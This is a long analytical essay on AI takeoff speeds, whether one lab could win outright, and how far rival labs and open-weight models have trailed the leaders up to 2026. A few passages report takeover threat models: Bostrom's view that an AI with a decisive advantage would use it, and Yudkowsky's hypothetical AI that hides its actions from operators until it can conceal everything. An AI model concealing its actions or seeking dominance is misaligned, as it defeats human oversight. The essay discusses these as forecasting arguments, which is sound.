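A project can be years ahead without dominating its rivals. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for 49 months, and it didn't use them to take control of the world. A participant in Grace's reading group doubted that it could have, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany.

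Others think the obstacle was political. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* guessed that killing millions of people would have been unacceptable when nobody could present it as self-defence. By 1953 the Soviet Union had 300 to 400 warheads, and the opportunity was gone. On this view, whether an advantage is decisive depends partly on what its holder is willing to do.

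Bostrom thought an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would be more likely than a group of people to use it. People tend to avoid large risks even when the expected gain is high, and they need the support of their allies and subordinates. Neither constraint might apply to an AI. His theory therefore gives more reason to fear a single winner if the AI acts on its own goals than if a company or government controls it.

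Nuclear weapons also increase the power a leading AI project would need to dominate its rivals. Two of Luisa Rodriguez's interview guests argued that even an AI-assisted first strike that was 95% effective would be an enormous gamble. Against 300 warheads, it would leave 15. An attacker would need to be almost certain of success, and it can't rehearse the attack on the real target. A superintelligence could still achieve dominance, but a lead big enough for a company to take over a market might be far too small to take over a nuclear power.

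### The fear of one winner at OpenAI

The founders of OpenAI took the possibility of a single winner seriously, according to emails made public by Elon Musk's later lawsuit against the company. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme stress and that it would be very bad if DeepMind won. The following year, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they shared his fear that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, could create an AI dictatorship, and that the same fear was a reason not to give Musk control of OpenAI.

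The emails show how fear that one project will win can lead people to start competing projects. People who expected DeepMind to lead, and worried about what would happen if it won, set up another project to catch up with it.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tried to limit the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). It promised that if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI later repeated the commitment in *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

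The clause suits a race with a clear leader better than one with several close rivals. If five labs are within six months of each other, all will reach the two-year mark at nearly the same time, and each can believe that the others should step aside for it. It would not help much if only one lab stepped aside. In the 36-month example, going from five teams to four raises the average gap between the first two from 6 months to just over 7.

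The new principles OpenAI published in 2026 no longer contain its promise to withdraw from the race, as Euronews (2026) reported, but the company is still concerned about a single winner. Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and he proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* likewise describes a future with widely distributed power as safer.

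### The industry Bostrom's theory implies

Bostrom expected few serious competitors. He observed that usually no more than a handful of projects pursue any specific technological goal, and compared the many people who design T-shirts with the few firms that develop graphics cards. Combined with his estimate of typical leads, this implies a small group of projects, months or perhaps a few years apart. He was much less definite about how large each project would be. A small team or even one person might be able to build a simple design, especially if earlier researchers had published most of what it needed, while a system with many parts to adjust would probably take a large project.

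Bostrom also thought governments would probably try to nationalise a project on their territory once they believed it was close to a takeoff, and might try to steal or sabotage foreign ones. He allowed that they might fail to notice in time.

The 36-month example gives a rough estimate of how often such an industry would end with one winner. Suppose five teams don't copy each other, and the leader wins if it finishes before the second team reaches the crossover. With a one-week takeoff, the leader almost always wins. With a one-year takeoff, it needs a 3-month lead, which it has about 65% of the time. With a ten-year takeoff, it needs a 30-month lead, which it has only about once in 8,000 races. If there are only two teams, the leader has a 3-month lead 84% of the time and a 30-month lead 3% of the time.

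These results depend on the range as well as on the takeoff. The average lag in Bostrom's six historical races was about 26 months. With two competitors, that lag would fit a range of more than six years instead of three. A wider range makes a single winner more likely, while copying has the opposite effect. For a moderate takeoff, it is hard to choose plausible numbers that rule out either one winner or several.

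So a reader of *Superintelligence* should have expected roughly an industry of five labs a few months apart, in which one could still become completely dominant a year or two later. Rivals always matching each other within weeks would be more surprising, since Bostrom thought that changing to a better approach could take many months.

Outsiders may also find the lead hard to measure. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race in which firms' internal systems are ahead of their public ones, and rivals see an advance only after a delay. If one lab releases its models two months after building them and another waits six, their products could appear on the same day even though the second lab is four months ahead. A four-month lead would hardly matter in a ten-year takeoff but could decide the race in a one-year takeoff.

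## Christiano and Drexler: gradual progress across firms and services

Unlike Bostrom, Christiano expected a slow takeoff, and he explained why in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Bostrom's colleague Eric Drexler questioned whether powerful AI would be a single system in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Both expected AI capabilities to improve gradually and in many places, but their theories imply different structures for the AI industry.

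### A four-year doubling before a one-year doubling

World output doubles about every 25 years. Christiano predicted that it would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about his debate with Yudkowsky. In the fast takeoff he argued against, growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of 30% growth in between, and whoever builds the crucial AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.

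The word "slow" is misleading here. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, more than six times the current rate. If each doubling then takes half as long as the one before, output grows eightfold in seven years and mathematically becomes infinite a year later. This would pass Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. The LessWrong post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

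Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner, because weaker systems would already be changing the world before superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky thought this phrasing was disingenuous. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so the large impact may also come at a later date.

A smooth takeoff can be very short. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses Open Philanthropy's measure, the time from 20% to full automation of cognitive work. It tentatively gives a 50% chance that this takes less than three years, 25% that it takes less than one year and 10% that it takes less than three months. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

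### The slightly worse system that comes first

Christiano's basic argument is that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. He claims that the slightly worse AI would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better one would. Few people would deny the first claim, so the argument depends on the second.

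Christiano based his case for gradual progress on investors' incentives. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform it, since that would have brought six months of enormous profits. Likewise, a rival could have bought a smaller military advantage earlier and used it to seize the leader's property.

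When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay online, Christiano applied the same reasoning to an intelligence explosion. If the final prototype could explode in a day, there must have been a system years earlier that could do it in a month, and that system would have exploded first. On this view, the process begins at a pace other projects can follow, with systems they have nearly matched. But the argument assumes that years of ordinary progress separate the slower explosion from the faster one. If the gap is only a week, rivals would have very little time after the earlier system appears.

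Christiano also had a reason to expect few large jumps in AI in particular. It is easier to improve something that has had little money spent on it. He thought that a jump like AlphaGo's happens when the best work in a field passes from individual programmers to a large lab, and that even AlphaGo's jump was worth only a few years of earlier progress. Later that month, he said that doing much better takes a lot of work in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors, and called this an extremely strong regularity.

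For example, a line of research that would cost $100 million and double a lab's performance might go untried for a long time in a field that spends $50 million a year. A field that spends $100 billion a year could fund a thousand such projects, so somebody has probably tried it already. In 2021 Christiano put spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to reach something like trillions before the most dramatic changes. By then, a project would be competing with everything the industry had already learned.

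Christiano said he would expect larger jumps in some circumstances. One was a sudden rise in spending, from $100 billion over the industry's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year. Another was a period in which people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then suddenly began doing so. In both cases, whoever moved first could make many easy improvements.

Christiano may have expected competition to work too quickly, since rivals can take many years to catch up even when the potential profits are huge. He thought Nvidia was selling its AI chips at about ten times their cost and that rivals would erode this markup. He bet against the company again after the previous year's bet had lost, and Nvidia went on to become one of the most valuable companies in the world.

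### Eleven arguments and 38 trends

AI Impacts published its review of arguments for a sudden jump the day before Christiano's essay appeared. The jump mattered to AI Impacts because it might let one project take over the world. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace (2018) wrote that a small group could also do this without any sudden step in technology, but that this seemed less likely.

The AI Impacts review covers eleven arguments. One is that self-improving AI would create a feedback loop. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate the world. Another is that AI has uneven skills. By the time a self-driving car is safe enough to sell, it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety would suddenly improve. But people usually combine a new technology with their own skills before it replaces them, as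 drivers do with computer navigation. AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing but still considered the question open.

Its most interesting reply is that a threshold in usefulness can cause a jump in performance with little change in value for money. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel at 500 metres a second, and existing guns fire them at 100. Manufacturers will pay up to nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun rather than wait for it to become cheap. Bullet speed then jumps, but the higher cost offsets most of the gain in usefulness. Nuclear weapons may be a real example, since they brought a huge jump in explosive power per kilogram, but not obviously per dollar.

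This is a good reason to expect smooth profits, but a weaker reason to expect closely matched projects. Whether one project can dominate the rest depends on what it can do, not on how much that ability cost. If only one country has fast guns, it has that advantage even if it paid a hundred times more for them. The reply does suggest that several rich projects would be pursuing the same threshold, since they could all see what it was worth.

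*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), the group's larger study of past technologies, covers 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of travel across the Atlantic. Ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at the previous rate in one step, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one large, clear jump | 32% |
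| Trends with a jump of any kind | 53% |
| Share of all progress that came from large, clear jumps | 14% |
| Chance of a large, clear jump in a given trend in a given year | About 0.1% |

The first figure is at best an upper limit for technology in general, because the researchers chose many of the trends for being jumpy. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big jumps in 12 of the 50 technologies in a separate sample. Its author guessed that about four of these, or 8% of the sample, would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and thought even this might be too high.

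These numbers mostly support Christiano's view, but Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed. Some came from smooth progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes gradually became faster and flew further, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When two pilots managed it in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner.

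A jump in the best technology also doesn't have to give its maker a long lead. The intercontinental missile cut the time to deliver a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes, but Bostrom estimated that the second superpower got such missiles only four months after the first.

Grace left open whether jumps are rarer when people put more effort into improving the thing being measured, which is the question that matters most for Christiano's argument. There is a hint that they are, since secondary features of products, such as the size of ships, had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. Neither of the study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a substantial jump, but two trends are too few to support a firm conclusion.

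### Thresholds, secrets and regulators

Going through *Takeoff Speeds* section by section in September 2021, Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have a slightly worse predecessor, but argued that the predecessor could contain 95% of the technology and have less than 10% of the impact. He pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. Similarly, the prototypes the Wright brothers built before their first successful aeroplane were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

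Yudkowsky thought gradual progress in a technology could still produce sudden changes in its results. He imagined an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. A slightly better AI that can hide everything has no reason to wait, so a small improvement in the ability to hide completely changes the AI's behaviour.

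Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered by returning to the nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes 0.999 more on average and keeps growing if it causes 1.001. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls this comparison confusing because coding assistants already make human researchers slightly faster, so the self-improvement loop may have started long before AI can run it alone.

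This disagreement bears on the number of labs. Christiano had in mind a feedback loop across the whole field. At some point AI makes people and AI together twice as productive at AI research, then perhaps twice as productive again six months later, and again three months after that. If most labs can use the same tools, they all speed up together. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a single system improves itself, so only its owner speeds up. Smooth progress across the industry today shows that the shared loop is working, but it doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's scenario.

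Yudkowsky's other main objection was that markets miss things. He thought Christiano's theory required AI to have no "secrets" in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of things people could find out but most haven't. Otherwise, someone might spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it. Companies were already spending billions on better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, but he knew of no other medium-sized team with Google's special chips that was trying to build a similar system.

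How crowded a field looks depends on how broadly it is defined. The Wright brothers had few competitors in powered flight but many in transport. A more recent essay, *Foom and doom 1*, also argues that a much better approach to AI could have gone unnoticed. It concedes that when the possible profits are extreme, sudden breakthroughs that could have come years earlier are rare, but it lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases. The suitcase example shows that a large industry can overlook a cheap idea, but it is weak evidence about AI because nobody was spending hundreds of billions of dollars to improve suitcases.

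Yudkowsky also doubted that even very useful AI would noticeably raise world output, because regulators and local opposition would keep it out of much of the economy. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car and still be waiting for approval when the world ended. This is a good objection to using the four-year test to tell the theories apart, since regulation could hold down growth while dozens of labs competed closely, and world output could double in four years before a single lab took over.

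The next day, Yudkowsky allowed that powerful AI might come from an approach that had already made some people rich and now had "dozens of competing chasers for the gold rush". He thought it less likely that this approach would lead all the way to powerful AI without a sharp change in direction. He pointed out that even in chipmaking, where companies invest billions, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had an advantage its rivals lacked. He also thought that a race among many competitors would still kill everyone.

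So by 2021 Yudkowsky had explicitly allowed for an industry much like the one Christiano expected. This makes his theory harder to test by watching the labs, as Christiano complained at the time. Christiano expected the value of Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, to start somewhere below $10 million a year and then roughly double every year. Yudkowsky replied that he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it.

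### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) argued from what AI systems already did, in a few slides of *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*. AI systems come from research and development, and they provide services by performing tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can automate it. Automating AI research then leads to AI technology that keeps improving itself, and eventually to services that cover nearly everything people want done.

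In this picture, AI services can build new ones without any single system having to rewrite its own code. Suppose a publisher wants a program that translates medical textbooks into Vietnamese. One service works out what the publisher needs, another designs and trains a translator, and a third tests it. The finished translator only translates. Ordinary software teams divide their work similarly, although Drexler expected machines to take over more and more of it.

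Drexler regarded the ability to develop new services on request as general intelligence in itself. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described agents, systems that pursue goals over time, as useful products of the technology rather than its centre. He also thought that automated research was the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, so his theory, like Christiano's, does not forecast slow change.

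Drexler presented his framework mostly as a description and partly as a recommendation. He thought that services would be easier to oversee than one all-purpose agent, and that competing services could check each other's work. But one company could own the services that design, train and test all the others, so dividing AI into services doesn't guarantee many firms. Drexler's argument is more about the structure of AI systems than about who sells them.

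### Lumpy innovations and lumpy tasks

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson separated two ideas that earlier debates had often treated as one. His own case against a local takeoff was that innovations rarely come in large steps. Drexler's case concerned whether one system has to do many tasks together or separate systems can each do a few. The size of innovations and the grouping of tasks can vary independently, which gives four kinds of industry.

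| | Most innovations are small | Some innovations are very large |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks separate easily | Many specialised suppliers, each with close rivals | One supplier can leap ahead in its own service but still needs the others |
| Tasks bundle together | Firms with similar general-purpose systems | One firm's general-purpose system can leave all the others behind |

Drexler's industry is in the top left box and Yudkowsky's is in the bottom right. Christiano said more about the size of innovations than about how tasks divide, so his theory could go in either box on the left.

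Several readers of Drexler's report thought that a single system would come to handle many tasks. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah noted that in deep learning, one network trained on a whole problem tends to beat a system assembled from parts. Shah agreed that collections of services would come first, because they need less computing, but he expected a single general agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

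Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, argued that many complex tasks don't split into separate pieces, and that making every module understandable to people would make the whole system uncompetitive. He also argued that combining many services that need similar abilities would probably be more efficient. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the report, worried that if people had to check each part of a project to cure cancer, the cure might arrive hours or months later than one from a unified agent. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which the delay would be a strong reason to prefer the agent, but found the cancer example close enough to be "unsettling".

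Hanson thought these objections repeated an old mistake. Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to end with a few enormous firms, and many people found this plausible. Most scholars now disagree, because firms often do better to buy things than to make them. Hanson thought that people who overestimate how easy it is to run a huge firm also overestimate how easy it is to build a huge piece of software without much internal structure. He expected AI systems with a much wider scope to need more structure than those of 2019.

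The comparison is useful, but it doesn't fully answer Shah and Ngo, because Hanson's evidence is about firms and they were talking about systems. A firm's size doesn't determine how general its programs are, since a large firm can sell hundreds of separate programs and a small one can sell a single program that does hundreds of jobs. Firms often struggle to grow because managers can't coordinate thousands of people with different knowledge and interests, a problem that one trained network doesn't have in the same form.

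Ngo's point about shared abilities has held up best. One language model can translate, write code and answer legal questions because these tasks draw on much of the same knowledge of language and the world. Drexler had already noted that broad knowledge of the world can improve translation. He meant this as a point about safety, since a system can know a great deal and still do only one job, but shared knowledge also affects costs.

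Suppose training a model with broad knowledge costs $1 billion, and adapting it to one service costs another $10 million. Fifty firms that each train and adapt their own model will spend a total of $50.5 billion. If they all adapt models from three competing suppliers instead, the total will be $3.5 billion, including the suppliers' training costs. Separate services can survive under these conditions, but most will depend on a few companies with general-purpose models.

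### The industries they imply

Christiano's theory implies many well-funded competitors, none of them far ahead. Each should improve in small steps, because its rivals have already found most of the easy gains. Revenue and investment should climb for years before AI outgrows human control. In the scenario he described to Yudkowsky, Google and its peers grow from about 1% of the US economy each to a combined 10% or 20%, which suggests a few giants and perhaps some challengers rather than hundreds of equal firms.

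Christiano's theory makes short leads likely, but a lab only a few months behind can still be much less capable than the leader. Christiano described AI research doubling its results in twelve months, then six, then three. If a lab stays three months behind throughout, it will be 84% as capable as the leader at first, then 71%, and finally 50%. Whether the lag shrinks depends on how much the labs still share. Kokotajlo revised his argument for a single winner because of this question.

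Drexler's theory implies many suppliers of narrow services. One firm might lead in translation, another in chip design and a third in testing other firms' models, and customers would combine their products. No supplier would need to be good at everything, so a lead in one service would give a firm little power over the rest. If one company's single model did most of these jobs better than the specialists, that would be evidence against the theory.

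Today several companies sell general-purpose models of similar ability. This fits Christiano's theory better than Drexler's, which would spread the work each model does over many specialised systems. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems, whereas language models let one general technology provide many services. Firms also adapt these models to particular jobs and sell the results, so part of the market he described exists, but it depends on far fewer companies than his theory suggests.

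## How far apart the leading labs have been since 2020

For nearly a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, no other company showed a language model of the same type and size. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, OpenAI released a model eight days later that scored higher on some tests and lower on others. The lag between the first lab and the second has shrunk from about a year to a few months or less. The figure depends on which tests one trusts, and on whether the lag is measured from when a lab finishes a model or from when customers can use it.

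### Four models and their first rivals

| Model | First release | First comparable rivals | Lag | What "comparable" rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | PanGu-α (Huawei), April 2021; Jurassic-1 (AI21), August 2021 | 11 to 14 months | Size, among models of the same type |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Gemini Ultra (Google), announced December 2023; Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), March 2024 | 9 to 12 months | Exam questions and users' votes |
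| o1 (OpenAI) | Preview September 2024, full version December 2024 | R1 (DeepSeek), January 2025; Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), March 2025 | 4 to 6½ months after the preview | Tests of mathematics, science and general ability |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), by 17 November 2026 | About a week | Each leads on some tests |

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training), about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Huawei's model had 200 billion, and the one from AI21, an Israeli start-up, had 178 billion. Google had already shown a model with up to 1.6 trillion in January 2021, but it was a different type that uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each word. Size is a poor guide to ability, however. Huawei trained its largest model on much less text than OpenAI used, and in 2022 DeepMind showed that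 a model with 70 billion parameters could beat one with 280 billion if it was trained on enough text.

Publication dates can make a lead look longer than it was. DeepMind's documentation dates Gopher, the larger of its two models, to December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but the company didn't reveal it for another year. OpenAI therefore seemed to the public to be eighteen months ahead of DeepMind, though its real lead was probably much shorter.

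It is also debatable which model first rivaled GPT-4. Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, against 86.4% for GPT-4, but Gemini had worked through each question many times. When it answered in the usual way, as GPT-4 had, it scored 83.7%. Claude 3 Opus has a better claim, because in late March 2024 it passed the newest version of GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. That was a year after GPT-4's release, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 another 218 days before that release, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Unless its rivals held their models back for as long, OpenAI's lead in finished models was longer than the release dates suggest.

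With o1, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem in many steps before they answer. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1's preview. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis judge that DeepSeek caught up only with its May 2025 update of R1, 8.5 months after the preview, because the January version still trailed by 12 points on their mix of tests. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI uses to combine many tests into one score, the full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it three and a half months later, at the end of March, with 144.6. The lag for this one breakthrough could therefore be anything from about a month (from the full o1 to the first R1) to more than eight.

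### The top of the table in 2026

Since the first reasoning models, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point equals a little under four weeks of progress by the leaders. On this scale, the big American labs were very close at the start of 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February, with scores of 155.3 and 155.9 in Epoch AI's data, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later with 156.6. The gap from first to third represented about five weeks of progress and was much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, since the plausible range for Opus 4.6 alone ran from 152 to 163. Meta matched Opus 4.6 in April.

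Google then seemed to fall behind. The Flash model it released in early September scored 157, about where OpenAI had been in March, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now scores 169. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon brought Google up to 166 in October, the closest it had been to the lead since February. Google had presumably been developing Gemini 4 for much of the year, so the public scores exaggerated both the fall and the recovery.

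Fable 5.2 raised the record from 169 to 174 on 9 November. A five-point gain would normally take the leaders about four months, but Astra was about two months old. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, noted that the score was above the trend but only one data point.

OpenAI responded quickly, but whether it caught up depends on the test. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra led in robotics and in building interactive 3D scenes. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reported results on 206 difficult professional tasks in fields such as chip design and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, and Gemini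 4 Carbon came fifth with 10.9%.

Prices also suggest a close race. Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 at 20% less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) described this as part of an industry price war. OpenAI then cut the price of the next Astra to $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output, matching Anthropic's prices. OpenAI would have had less reason to do this if its product had no close substitute.

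### Chinese and open-weight models

Every model to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete on their own, found a similar gap in 2025, when DeepSeek's mid-year models were about as capable as the best American models from late 2024.

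Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measures the gap between American and Chinese models by users' votes instead of in months. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points on Chatbot Arena and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Fortune (2026). A difference of 300 points means that voters prefer the stronger model about 85% of the time. By March 2026, Chinese models had nearly closed the gap. But voters mostly ask everyday questions, which two models can answer equally well even if only one can do a week of difficult engineering. So Chinese models could still be several months behind despite a small gap on the Arena.

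The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, which means anyone can download their trained parameters. Measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones therefore largely reflect the lag of Chinese models too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several such measurements. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives one for cybersecurity, and *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

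| Measured by | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability (ECI) | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability (ECI) | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, for a model of June 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
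| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match the first leading models for agent work | 4.8 and 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows are the most informative because developers can train on tasks that resemble a public test, and the lag roughly doubles on tests where they can't. Interconnects AI likewise finds open-weight models very far behind on a few unusual tests, though it considers them closer overall than many people expected. The lag in general ability is therefore probably longer than the four months measured with the ECI.

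Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open-weight models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. Open-weight models needed nearly 17 months to match GPT-3.5 Turbo, 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and 4.8 and 6 months to match the first leaders in agent work, which includes writing software and using a computer. The trend is based on three eras, and 6 months is more than half of 8.5. The conclusion also seems to conflict with Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag, which rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026.

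Both can be right, because a follower can reach each milestone sooner than before without getting closer to a leader who has also sped up. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 matched Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, but by then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and, four days earlier, Opus 4.7.

The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. Nearly all of these measurements are of the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, gives an example from June 2026. On a general index, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The forward-looking gap, which is the one that matters for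 a takeoff, is the time GLM's successors need to reach 60, and nobody can measure that until one of them does.

### How the followers kept up

The simplest explanation is that labs read each other's papers. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, and OpenAI built GPT-3 on it. DeepSeek has published several of its own methods, which its richer rivals are free to use. Even a sparse description can be enough for others to nearly match a result. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, with little public information.

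Labs can sometimes reproduce a rival's advance knowing only that it is possible, which Epoch AI calls the "four minute mile" effect. OpenAI said little about how it had trained o1, but several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less computation. Epoch's estimate of the computation used for R1 is a tenth of its rough guess for o1. But Cloutier and colleagues note that every major lab was already publishing research on letting models think for longer by mid-2024, before o1 came out, so the quick response was partly parallel discovery.

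Most labs now train large transformers on text and then improve them by trial and error, so they can usually borrow each other's methods with little change, as Hanson predicted. Skills can also pass directly from one company's model to another's. DeepSeek trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own model, R1. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought this kind of transfer would be difficult even between AIs that started with the same code.

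A lab can improve its model by training on the outputs of a rival's model, without access to the rival model itself. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude's answers. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, and about 4 billion are enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1. Epoch AI guesses that the technique lets a lab reach similar results with several times less computation, but says the evidence is patchy. The gain also varies by subject. It was equivalent to several orders of magnitude of computation on one mathematics test, but was much smaller on a test of graduate-level science.

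Ideas also spread when researchers change labs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Meta lost researchers to the French start-up Mistral. Meta is perhaps the best evidence that a rich company can regain a leading position by spending heavily. After its Llama 4 models disappointed in 2025, it recruited heavily from rivals for a new lab, whose team began work that summer. By April 2026 its Muse Spark had an ECI score of 155, three points behind OpenAI's newest model. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found Muse Spark 1.3 about level with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 on coding. Meta changed its staff, spending and methods at about the same time, so it's hard to say how much the hiring contributed.

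Suppliers of chips and computing mostly serve competing labs. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra through Amazon's cloud service, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, although Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest backers. Google has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with chips while competing with it. A lab with a hardware advantage can therefore have a supplier that also helps its competitors. Nobody seems to have measured how much this narrows the gaps between labs, but it means that no leading American lab has exclusive access to the best hardware.

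Knowing exactly how a rival built a model is much less useful to a lab that can't pay for the training run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that yearly investment by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release. More money doesn't guarantee a better model, though. By Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, xAI used more than seven times as much computation to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5 a month later, yet Grok 4 scored almost three points lower.

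### What pulls labs apart

The leading labs have become much more secretive since 2020. The GPT-3 paper gave the model's size and described its training data. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave neither the size nor the training method, and cited competition as one of the reasons. With o1, OpenAI also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly to stop competitors from learning from it. This secrecy may have done little to slow competitors. The first good rivals to GPT-4 took about as long to appear as the first rivals to GPT-3, and the first rivals to o1 took less time.

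A rival lab would lag behind the leaders even if it learned everything about a new model on the day of its release, because it would still need perhaps three months for a training run. In that time, the leaders would normally gain another three or four ECI points. Rivals rarely know everything, though. MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) use much more of their computation for experiments than for final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy the leaders.

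Experiments are expensive, which gives the leading labs a large advantage. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. Epoch AI thinks copying can make up for part of a tenfold difference but probably not all of it, because ideas and people also flow from poor labs to rich ones. It reports that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

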